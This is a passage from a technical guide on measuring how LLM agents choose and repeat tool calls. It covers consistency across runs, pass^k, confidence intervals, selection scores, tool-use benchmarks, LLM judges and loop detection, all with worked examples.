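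A program that matches results to calls across a whole trace can therefore attach a result to the wrong call. Two calls with different results might then seem to have the same result, which would distort any count of unneeded calls. Guo avoided this by matching each result only to the calls in the response just before it. A harness can also create its own identifiers, as in the log entry for step 7.

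### How much repeated runs differ

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent may handle the same request differently each time. In one of Wang and Sang's checks, a model attempted 100 programming problems twice with different random seeds. Its first program differed between the two attempts on 95 of the problems, and it solved 16 of them in only one attempt. Running each request once therefore can't show whether the agent gets a request wrong always or only occasionally.

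In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in tool calls. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any difference between runs came from the model.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the smallest number of tool names that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other:

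similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sequence)

The invented trace has seven calls and the reference has four. Removing both `measure_area` calls and the second `export_table` makes them match, so their similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. For arguments, the score at each step is the number of values the two runs share, divided by the number of distinct values across both runs. Both scores are averages over all pairs of runs.

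| Model | Similarity of tool sequences | Similarity of arguments | Different sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The averages were 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered them to 0.79 and 0.52. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

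Some of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Some came from the scoring, which compared calls by position, so an extra call near the start of one run would misalign every later call.

When a model's tool sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90 across runs, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. But success required the agent to use all the required tools, so a run that skipped one could lower both similarity and the success rate. Consistency also can't replace reference calls, because an agent that called `measure_area` instead of `count_objects` in all ten runs would still have a perfect similarity score.

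Sixty percent of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests monitoring only those steps, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged about three calls, so the finding may not hold for longer runs.

Before each run, the harness should restore the starting state given in the test record. Otherwise a later run may begin with `scan7.csv` already there.

### The chance of succeeding every time

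An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten may be too unreliable for someone who uses it every day. The measure *pass^k* estimates the probability that *k* runs of a request would all succeed. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, define it as

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where *n* is the number of runs, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three runs. In C(8, 3) = 56 of them, all three succeeded. So pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467.

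Cubing the success rate gives 0.8³ = 0.512, which is slightly too high on average when the number of runs is small. Averaging over requests before cubing causes a much larger error. If an agent always succeeds on one request and always fails on another, pass^3 is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Cubing the overall success rate of 0.5 would give 0.125.

"Success" can be any result with a yes or no answer, such as choosing all the right tools or making no exact repeats.

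Pass^k can differ between agents even when their ordinary success rates are similar. Xu, Saghir and colleagues gave coding agents 65 software faults to fix, with ten runs each. Some agents had only a command line, and others also had simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Overall success rates were similar with and without the extra tools, but for the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, the tools raised pass^9 from 0.020 to 0.094.

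Ten runs are too few to measure that ratio well. With *n* = 10, a request with one failure has a pass^9 of 0.1 and one with two failures has 0, so one unlucky run makes a large difference. With 30 runs per request, the scores were 0.027 and 0.087, a ratio of 3.2, so the improvement was real but smaller than it had first appeared.

### How certain is a score?

Suppose that an agent chooses correctly on 90 of 100 independent requests, with one run each. The true rate for requests of this kind could be somewhat higher or lower. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is the Wilson formula:

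(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If a tester drew many sets of 100 requests and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Now suppose the tester runs each request ten times and gets 900 successes in 1,000 runs. Putting 1,000 into the formula gives an interval of 88% to 92%, which is usually too narrow because runs of the same request share its wording, tools and difficulty. If the agent succeeded in all ten runs of 90 requests and failed in all ten runs of the other 10, the tester would learn nothing about other requests from the extra runs, and the interval should still be 83% to 94%.

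Most cases lie in between. For *m* requests with *r* runs each, the number of independent results that would be equally informative is roughly

*mr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same request. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 182 independent ones, and the interval is about 85% to 94%.

A tester can avoid estimating *ρ* by resampling whole requests:

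1. Calculate the average score for each of the 100 requests over its ten runs.
2. Draw 100 requests at random from the set, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
3. Average their scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest span the 95% interval.

Rewordings of one request should be drawn together, because they are likely to succeed or fail together. The same dependence arises when several models attempt the same tasks. Yagubyan acknowledges that it would have been more appropriate to analyze the 19 shared tasks as a sample of possible tasks.

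For a fixed total number of runs, testing more requests usually gives a more precise overall score than repeating each request more times. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents have attempted the same requests, a tester can compare their results request by request. This removes much of the variation due to difficulty, since a hard request is hard for both. With one run per request, only the requests on which one agent succeeded and the other failed help show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of these requests is equally likely to favour either one. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

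Wang and Sang used this test on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model solved 53 of 100 programming problems with the unsuitable parser and 62 after they changed the parser, the template and its examples. After the change, it solved 16 problems it had previously failed and failed 7 it had previously solved. Coin tosses would split these 23 problems at least that unevenly 9.3% of the time, so the nine-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

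Another comparison had a much clearer result. Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to write a function and submit it to a test-running tool, but on 22 of 100 problems it tried to call the unwritten function instead. A setting that restricted its output to valid calls eliminated all 22 errors and introduced no new ones. If the setting were equally likely to fix or introduce an error, the probability of all 22 changes going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²², or about 1 in 2 million.

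If each request has several runs, the tester can subtract one agent's average score from the other's for each request, then resample the requests as before. If the interval for the average difference excludes zero, that is evidence that one agent is better.

A tester who makes many comparisons will find some apparent differences by chance. Wang and Sang's new parser settings also seemed to help on a larger set of 300 problems, where the number solved rose from 160 to 178. The test gave a probability of 3.85%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But because they had run 27 such tests, they divided the threshold by 27, lowering it to about 0.19%. The improvement on the 300 problems did not meet this stricter threshold, although the Llama result did.

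## Scoring whether the right tool was chosen

Most selection scores compare the tool names in a trace with the names in the reference calls. *Precision* is the share of the agent's choices that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the required choices that the agent made. Unneeded tools lower precision, and missing tools lower recall. *F1* combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high:

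F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three depend on whether the tester counts different tools or individual calls.

### Scoring the invented trace

The agent in the invented trace used five different tools: `load_image`, `denoise`, `measure_area`, `count_objects` and `export_table`. Four of them are in the reference, so the agent's set-based precision is 4/5. It used every tool in the reference, so its recall is 1.

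But the trace contains seven calls. To score them separately, the tester matches each reference call with at most one call in the trace. This leaves both `measure_area` calls and the second export unmatched, and precision falls to 4/7. If a reference call could match several calls in the trace, the second export would count as correct because its tool is in the reference, and precision would be 5/7.

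Sequence matching also checks the order of tool calls. An exact match requires the same tools as the reference, in the same order, with no extra calls. An in-order match allows extra calls as long as the reference calls appear in the right order.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based precision | 4 of 5 different tools | 0.800 |
| Set-based recall | 4 of 4 reference tools | 1.000 |
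| Set-based F1 | 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 | 0.889 |
| Precision by call | 4 of 7 calls | 0.571 |
| Recall by call | 4 of 4 reference calls | 1.000 |
| F1 by call | 2 × 0.571 × 1 / 1.571 | 0.727 |
| Exact sequence match | 7 calls against 4 | Fail |
| In-order match | Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 | Pass |

Exact matching is too strict if the agent makes a harmless extra call, so the tester should remove optional calls such as `list_scans` before comparing. If the calls can come in several valid orders, a match with any of them should count. In-order matching is too lenient, because an agent that called all twelve tools over and over would eventually pass.

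Set-based F1 ignores repeated calls. If the agent had exported the table 50 times, its set-based F1 would still be 0.889, while its F1 by call would fall to 0.14. Agents with similar set-based F1 can therefore have very different redundancy rates. On one set of tasks in *LAMMI-Pathology*, the agent with the highest set-based F1 (0.436) had a redundancy rate of 0.355, while another agent with almost the same F1 (0.427) had a rate of only 0.036.

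F1 can also rank runs in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent loads scan 7, removes the noise, counts the cells and stops. It has made three correct calls and missed one, so its F1 by call is 0.857. The first agent scored lower, at 0.727, even though only it gave the user a table. Reporting precision and recall separately would show that the first agent did unneeded work and the second left the job unfinished.

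### Tool names and arguments

None of the scores in the table checks arguments, so an agent that loaded scan 8 instead of scan 7 could still get full marks.

Arguments therefore need a separate score, which is the share of calls to the right tool whose arguments satisfy the rules in the test record. In the invented trace, all four paired calls satisfy the rules, so this score is 4/4. The score excludes calls to the wrong tool so that a single selection error doesn't lower both scores.

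Comparing calls as text, even with normalised arguments, could fail a correct call in which the model left out an optional argument. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the structure of the calls instead. A program parses the model's output into a function name and a set of named arguments. The call passes if it meets four conditions:

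- The function name matches the reference.
- Every required argument is present.
- The model has not invented any arguments.
- Each value has the right type and is on a list of accepted values.

This check is fast and gives the same result every time because it doesn't run the calls. But it can't verify a value that exists only during the run, such as the identifier of image B. For conversations with several turns, the leaderboard runs the calls and compares the resulting state of the simulated software with the expected state.

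The leaderboard now covers single requests, conversations and agentic tasks (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*). Many of its tests offer the model only a few functions (*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*), so a high score on those tests is better evidence that a model fills in arguments correctly than that it can find the right tool among many.

### Direct and indirect requests

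*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested tool names and arguments separately on a larger scale, with 5,670 requests and 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel, finance and music. The researchers removed tools that did the same job as another so that each request would have one correct set of tools.

Some requests need several independent calls. Each has a direct version and an indirect version with the same reference calls. The direct version might ask the agent to sort hotels by review score, and the indirect version might ask for hotels "with good record". Other requests need a chain of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. To build the chains, the researchers mapped which tools' outputs could serve as other tools' inputs, then wrote sequences by hand.

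The benchmark's *exact match* score requires the right tool names and ignores arguments. *Inclusion* is recall, the share of the required tools that the model called. A *usage* score checks the arguments. The table shows results for six of the ten models, each of which was given all the tools in the request's field.

| Model | Exact match, direct | Exact match, indirect | Inclusion, indirect | Exact match, chains |
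|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.807 |
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.693 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.821 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.583 |

Indirect wording did far more damage than dependence between calls. These models date from 2025, so the size of the drop may have changed.

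Inclusion shows what kind of failure lies behind an exact match score. Every exact match has an inclusion of 1, so the average inclusion of the failed runs is

(inclusion − exact match) / (1 − exact match)

For Claude 4 on indirect requests, this gives (0.668 − 0.445) / 0.555, or about 0.40, so its typical failure included some of the right tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on direct requests, where inclusion was 0.854, the result is only 0.02. Its failed runs contained almost none of the required tools, which is odd because direct requests spell out what to do. Missing or unreadable output seems a more likely cause than poor tool selection, since a model that confused two similar tools or added one too many would still have got most of the others right.

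Exact match may also be too strict for indirect requests. GPT-5 mini gave a correct final answer to 38.0% of them but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%. So in at least 22.5% of these runs, it used a different set of tools and still reached an answer that the grader accepted.

All the models did worse as the number of required tools grew, and the steepest drop came between three tools and five. He and colleagues see a bottleneck there, but the same pattern can occur without one. If a model had a 90% chance of choosing each tool correctly, independent of its other choices, it would choose all the tools correctly in 73% of three-tool requests, 59% of five-tool requests and 48% of seven-tool requests. Its steepest drop would also come between three tools and five. A constant accuracy per tool does not explain why the scores of Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini fell sharply beyond seven tools.

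When the researchers read the failed runs, they found four patterns:

- Models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music.
- They chose a tool by its description and overlooked the arguments it needed. Kimi K2 did this much less often than the others.
- They made unneeded calls. Asked about the airport in Zurich, one model also fetched the codes of every airport in the world.
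- They misunderstood indirect requests and chose irrelevant tools.

### Should the agent have called a tool at all?

The scores so far apply only to requests that need a tool. To score the decision to call one, a tester can sort requests into a two-by-two table by whether each request needs a tool and whether the agent called one. If 60 of 100 requests need a tool, one row holds those 60 and the other holds the remaining 40.

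| | Agent called a tool | Agent called no tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool needed** | 57 | 3 |
| **No tool needed** | 12 | 28 |

The agent made the right decision on 85 of the 100 requests. It failed to call a tool on 3 of the 60 requests that needed one (5%) and called one on 12 of the 40 that didn't (30%). These two error rates are more useful than the overall 85%, which depends on the mix of requests. If 90 of the 100 requests had needed a tool, an agent that always called one would have scored 90%.

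The bottom row can include requests that need a tool the agent doesn't have and requests that need a clarifying question. An agent that answers "Crop image B" with a general explanation of cropping is right not to call a tool, but it should have asked which part to keep. Its answer would still appear as correct in the table, so the tester has to check the reply separately.

Whether a request needs a tool can depend on the model. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, When2Tool, around this fact. It has three kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions:

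- Calculations range from 235 × 48 to arithmetic with trillions.
- Factual questions range from the capital of France to details of invented places, which no model could have learned.
- Procedures range from reading one line of code to following a program through 20 rounds.

The researchers forced each model to answer without tools, then labelled the task as not needing a tool for that model if it succeeded and as needing one if it failed. This is a practical way to fill in the rows of the table, although a lucky guess gets the same label as real knowledge.

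Sun and colleagues tested six open models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B. With no special instructions, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. These totals show overuse, but to fill in the two-by-two table, the tester needs the number of tasks with at least one call, which can't be worked out from the totals because a model may make several calls on one task.

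Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced both kinds of call. On average, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while on hard tasks they made 0.35 fewer calls and lost 11.1 points. Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool avoided some unneeded calls, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. A tester who saw only the two-by-two table might conclude that this model had decided against using tools.

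The models' internal activity contained better information about whether a task needed a tool than their behaviour suggested. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside each model just before it began to respond. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used its prediction to write the first sentence of the response, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This reduced tool calls by 0.48 per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly had reduced calls by about as much, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

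### Averaging by call or by request

Suppose an agent handles ten requests. Nine need a single call, and the agent chooses correctly each time. On the tenth, it makes 11 calls, only 2 of them correct. Its selection accuracy could be any of these:

- 55% by call, since 11 of its 20 calls were correct
- 92% by request, the average of nine scores of 100% and one of 18%
- 90% by whole request, since it got nine of the ten entirely right.

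Averaging by call gives long runs more weight, so a single request on which the agent gets stuck can dominate the score. A tester may want this when each call costs money. Averaging by request better reflects what a typical user experiences. Neither average measures how often a user gets a flawless run; that requires the share of requests in which every tool choice was correct.

Scoring whole dialogues instead of single requests can change an agent's score without changing which agent ranks first. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) ran nine models through 2,620 dialogues of three requests each. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, resolving 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues. The models ranked almost identically under both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

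### Comparing accuracy with chance

Scores from menus of different lengths need a correction for chance before a tester can compare them. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* applies this one to retrievers:

bits = log₂(observed success rate / random success rate)

Each bit represents a doubling of the retriever's success rate over chance. If one tool in a library of *N* is right, a random list of *K* tools includes it with probability *K*/*N*. The researchers pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard. Lists of 50 functions included the right one for 90.8% of requests, and lists averaging 7.4 functions included it for 90.3%. Random lists of those sizes would include it about 13.5% and 2% of the time, so the long lists score about 2.7 bits and the short ones about 5.5.

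The same formula works for the model's own choice, with a random success rate of 1/*K*. A model that chooses correctly 60% of the time earns 2.3 bits with 8 tools and 6.3 bits with 128. Bits are less helpful for comparing strong models, though. An improvement from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors but adds less than a tenth of a bit. Another common correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

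Chance-corrected accuracy is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always choosing the right tool. A model with 60% accuracy scores 0.54 when choosing among 8 tools and 0.60 when choosing among 128.

Both corrections assume that every wrong tool is equally likely to be chosen. A tester could therefore raise an agent's corrected score by adding 100 calendar tools to the invented program's menu, even though no competent model would choose them for a microscope scan. The corrected score is most useful when reported with a description of the wrong tools.

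The paper also tested whether shorter lists help a model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one function for each of 120 requests. The adaptive lists in the table varied in length, depending on the level of confidence suggested by the retriever's scores.

| List shown to the model | Right tool on the list | Model chose it when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
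| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The paper emphasises the rise from 87.1% to 93.1%. These figures exclude requests for which the right tool was not on the list, and the adaptive lists omitted the right tool for more of the difficult requests. A random pick would succeed about half the time from a list of two and a fifth of the time from a list of five, so some of the rise comes from having fewer tools to choose from. Across all requests, the lists of five led to 88 correct choices and the adaptive lists to 86, a difference too small to mean much.

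Some of the model's calls that were marked wrong may have been correct, because the pooled library contained both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, but the test accepted only one function per request.

### Do long menus make selection impossible?

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, use the same measure to make a stronger argument. If *R* tools in the library are relevant to a task, the probability that a random list of *K* contains at least one of them is

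1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

As the list grows, this probability approaches 1 and even a perfect retriever can hardly beat chance. The researchers call this a collapse and estimate that it happens when *K* × *R* / *N* reaches 3 to 5. Their example is an agent with 58 tools, 4 of them relevant. A random list of 5 tools includes a relevant one 31% of the time, so a perfect retriever can earn 1.7 bits. If the agent sees all 58 tools, the list is certain to include a relevant one, so the score is 0 bits. The researchers suggest this is why agents with many tools often choose the wrong one.

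The calculation is correct, but it describes the list of *K* tools shown to the model, not the model's choice from that list. A list of every tool always contains the right one, so it scores 0 bits however well or badly the model chooses. The model could still do much better than chance. If it had to name the four relevant tools, a random guess would be right once in 424,270 attempts.

The proposed threshold also can't explain why long menus hurt performance. When the model sees every tool, *K* equals *N*, so *K* × *R* / *N* is *R*. A task with four relevant tools scores 4 whether the menu has 12 tools or 500. Yet the success rate in *ToolBottleneckBench* fell when the menu grew from 8 tools to 128 while the necessary tools stayed the same.

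Repantis and colleagues found that extra documents can make a model less accurate. When a model sorted messages into topics, increasing the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 100 lowered its accuracy from 66% to 50% with one retriever and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure comes from only 50 questions. The result is a reason to keep lists short, but it supports the simpler explanation that irrelevant text distracts the model.

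### Using a model as the judge

When a tester has no reference calls, or a request has too many valid solutions to list, another language model can read the trace and judge the agent's choices.

He et al. had Claude 4 rate how well each set of calls could satisfy the request. Its average ratings followed exact match closely. For Claude 4's own runs, the average rating was 8.5 on direct requests and 4.9 on indirect ones, and the exact-match scores were 0.846 and 0.445. The researchers conclude that the judge is a good substitute for reference calls. Matching averages are weak evidence of that, because a judge's errors on individual runs can cancel out.

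A better test compares the judge with people, run by run. Suppose a person and a judge both label 100 tool choices.

| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: right** | 76 | 4 |
| **Person: wrong** | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 88 choices, which sounds good. But a judge that called every choice right would agree on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula used above for accuracy:

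kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person calls 80% of the choices right and the judge 84%. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or 70.4%, of the choices. They actually agree on 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Kappa is 0 for the judge that approves everything.

The table also shows that the judge approves 95% of right choices and 40% of wrong ones. A tester can use these rates to adjust its verdicts on a larger set:

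estimated share right = (share approved − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40)

If the judge approves 73% of another agent's choices, the estimated share of correct choices is 60%. This assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents, so the human labels should cover every agent in the comparison.

In ToolTurns, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged whether the agent had fully resolved each request. Its kappa with human labels was 0.68. It also rated each dialogue for qualities such as consistency, relevance and efficiency. For those ratings, kappa with partial credit for near misses was 0.53. The judge was one of the nine models tested, but it finished last on resolved requests, so any bias in its own favour can't have helped it much.

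Quality ratings and success rates ranked the agents very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest quality rating and the second-lowest success rate. It made the fewest calls, 3.6 per dialogue, and rarely contradicted a tool's result, so it was rated highly even when it gave up. In one dialogue about a Samsung phone, where the phone database was faulty, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.925 for quality but resolved none of the three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 and resolved all three, because it told the user that the database was unreliable and answered from its own knowledge.

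Neither verdict measures tool selection. The judge accepted Claude Opus 4.8's answers even though the model's database calls had contributed nothing to them. To score selection, a tester has to ask the judge whether the model chose the right tool, and show the judge the list of available tools, the request, and the results the model had at that step.

Some of the judge's mistakes show why that context matters. In one dialogue, a tool reported the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. When the user asked for a breakdown, a different tool returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge labeled those figures as invented because it had only the part of the trace for the second request. In another case, a time-zone tool did not account for daylight saving time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct time, and the judge marked the answer as a failure because it contradicted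 the tool. Gholami and colleagues have not established how much such mistakes affect their scores.

Because human labels are expensive, a tester can also check a judge by planting errors in correct traces. For example, in a correct trace for scan 7, the tester replaces the `count_objects` call and its result with a `measure_area` call and its result, then checks whether the judge flags the error. The tester can also make harmless changes, such as adding an initial call to `list_scans`, to check whether the judge flags too many calls.

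## Counting repeated and removable calls

Low precision by call shows that an agent made unneeded calls, but not whether those calls repeated earlier work. Identifying repeats requires a rule for what counts as one, and researchers use several. The table applies four such rules, and a broader rule for removable calls, to the invented trace. In that trace, the agent calls `measure_area` at steps 3 and 4 and `export_table` at steps 6 and 7.

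| What the tester counts | Condition | Steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Same tool and same normalised arguments as an earlier call | 4 and 7 |
| Near-duplicate | Same tool and closely similar arguments, sometimes also a similar result | 4 and 7 |
| Repeated state and action | Same action as before, with the software in the same state | 4 |
| Cycle between tools | A pattern of calls that starts again, such as A, B, A, B | None |
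| Removable call | The task loses nothing if the tester deletes the call or merges it into another | 3, 4 and 7 |

The rules are ordered only roughly from strict to loose. For example, step 7 is an exact repeat, but the software was in a new state because `scan7.csv` did not exist before step 6.

### Normalising the arguments

To find exact repeats, a program first rewrites every call in a standard form. It sorts the arguments by name, fills in default values, and writes numbers and dates in one format. For example, `measure_area(image=B)` and `measure_area(min_size=0, image=B)` become identical if the default minimum cell size is 0. The program should not sort the items inside an argument if their order matters, as in a list of filters to apply.

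Identifiers that the software creates can make repeated calls look different. If the agent calls `denoise(image=A)` twice, the program may return image B and then image C, with identical pixels. If the agent then counts the objects in B and in C, the log shows two different calls. A tester can replace each identifier with the call that produced it, so that both calls become "count the objects in the denoised version of image A".

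Normalisation can also merge distinct calls. *CANDID* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's loop detector treats clicks at nearly the same position as equal and keeps the full text of anything the agent types, but it records only the kind of action for most others. This coarse rule raises false alarms, so the agent's model reviews the task, the current screen and the recent steps before the software treats a repeat as a loop.

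Some detectors search only part of the trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that hashes each call and reports a loop if the same hash appears twice within *W* steps. This window suits a monitor that must react during the run. A tester with a finished trace can compare each call with all the earlier ones.

### How similar is a near-duplicate?

Most rules for near-duplicates use *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

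J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a near-duplicate of an earlier one if the tool names match, the words of the arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8, and the results have a similarity of at least 0.9. *LAMMI-Pathology* uses a threshold of 0.7 for the arguments and ignores the results.

These thresholds suit long search queries better than short arguments. Suppose the agent measures the cells in image B with a minimum size of 50 and then of 60. If each argument name and each value counts as one word, the calls share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6 and neither rule would flag the second call. When two calls have *k* words each and differ in one, their similarity is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which reaches 0.8 only when each call has at least nine words.

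The opposite error happens with long queries. A search for "average annual rainfall in the capital city of Austria 2010" and the same search with "Australia" in place of "Austria" have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, although they are different questions. A rule that compares only arguments would flag the second search, but Ye and colleagues' condition on the results would normally exempt it. A tester should therefore read a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs and choose a threshold for each tool.

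### Repeated results, repeated states and cycles

A repeated call is more clearly wasteful if nothing has changed since the first one. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, test this by comparing results. If *a*ₜ is the call at step *t*, *κ*(*a*ₜ) its normalised form and *o*ₜ its result, then

step *t* is a repeat if (*κ*(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ) = (*κ*(*a*ᵢ), *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

The rate of repeated calls depends on the counting rule. On the CodeGym task set, the open model Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 69.8% of tasks, and made a repeated call that returned the same result in 57.3%. The difference probably comes mostly from repeats that returned a different result.

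This rule is easy to apply because the trace already contains the results, but it can miss repeats when the wording of the results differs slightly. In the invented trace, the first export returns "file saved" and the second returns "same file saved again", so the second would count as a call with a new result. If every result included the current time, no call would count as a repeat. The tester therefore has to normalise results as well.

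Another approach compares the state of the software. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-based games. Before each action, a program hashes a description of the agent's situation, including its location, what it carries and which actions are possible. The description leaves out the step number and the growing history because they would make every state look new. The program counts how often the agent has taken the same action in the same state and labels it a repeated step from the third time onward.

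With Ajenifujah and colleagues' welding tools, the state would include the loaded weld, so classification calls for different welds would not match.

All these rules can miss an agent that repeats a cycle of tools. Suppose it denoises an image, sharpens the result, denoises that, and so on. Each call has a new image as its input, so there are no exact repeats. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work, therefore has two categories. A "duplicate step" is a call very similar to an earlier one, with no substantive change in between. A "tool call chain" is a local pattern such as A, B, A, B, or a series of retries of one tool.

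*TIDE* (2026) measures how much of a run such circles take up. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and its *loop ratio* is the share of all actions spent on cycles that immediately repeat the previous one. If an agent turns an open image right, left, right, left, right, left, it completes the same two-step cycle three times. The first cycle is not counted because it might have been a reasonable experiment. The other four actions are, so the loop ratio is 4/6.

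People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Two annotators labelled 200 traces for He, Jia and colleagues, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for duplicate steps and 0.66 for tool call chains. An automatic detector found 85% of the traces with duplicate steps, and 86% of the traces it flagged contained them. The researchers tuned its thresholds on 80 of the 200 traces, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

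### When a repeat is legitimate

Four common situations call for the same request twice. Comparing results exempts some of these repeats but not others.

| Situation | Example | Does comparing results exempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | Asking every minute whether a slow job has finished | Only when the answer changes |
| Fetching the next page | Calling `next_page` with no arguments until the list ends | Yes, if the pages differ |
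| Retrying a temporary fault | Asking again after "server busy" | Only if the new attempt returns something else |
| Rereading after a change | Running a program's tests again after an edit | Only if the output has changed |

The last row shows why an unchanged result doesn't prove that a call was wasted. A programmer who edits a program and sees the same test fail again learns that the edit didn't work. He, Jia and colleagues exempt such checks, along with commands whose output changes over time and deliberate batch processing. Their annotators recorded an exemption for duplicate steps in 8% of cases.

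Retries need more care when the call changes something, because after a timeout the model may not know whether the first attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents on business tasks with faults of this kind. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. When activating a customer's account, they sent duplicate messages, which counted as a failure. In the invoice-recording task, the final record often looked correct despite the extra writes. It is safer to check whether the first attempt succeeded before repeating it, so a tester can accept that check as a legitimate extra call and count an unchecked second write as an error.

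These exemptions belong in the test records, written before the runs. For each tool, the test author can note whether its results vary with time, whether it returns results in pages, whether it changes the software's state, and how many retries are reasonable. A simple program can then keep a counter that increases whenever a call changes that state. Two identical calls count as a repeat only if the counter has not changed between them.

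The counter would miss an agent that kept making a useless edit and rereading the file, because every edit changes the state. A tester who uses the counter should also look for cycles, and report the number of repeats before and after exemptions.

### Measuring repetition in the invented trace

None of the repeats in the invented trace has a legitimate reason. They give these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
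|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats per call | Steps 4 and 7, out of 7 calls | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Repeated pairs | Steps 3–4 and 6–7, out of 21 pairs | 2/21 = 0.10 |
| Removable calls per call | Steps 3, 4 and 7, out of 7 calls | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Calls over reference | 7 calls against 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| The same, with repeats charged twice | (7 + 2) against 4 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

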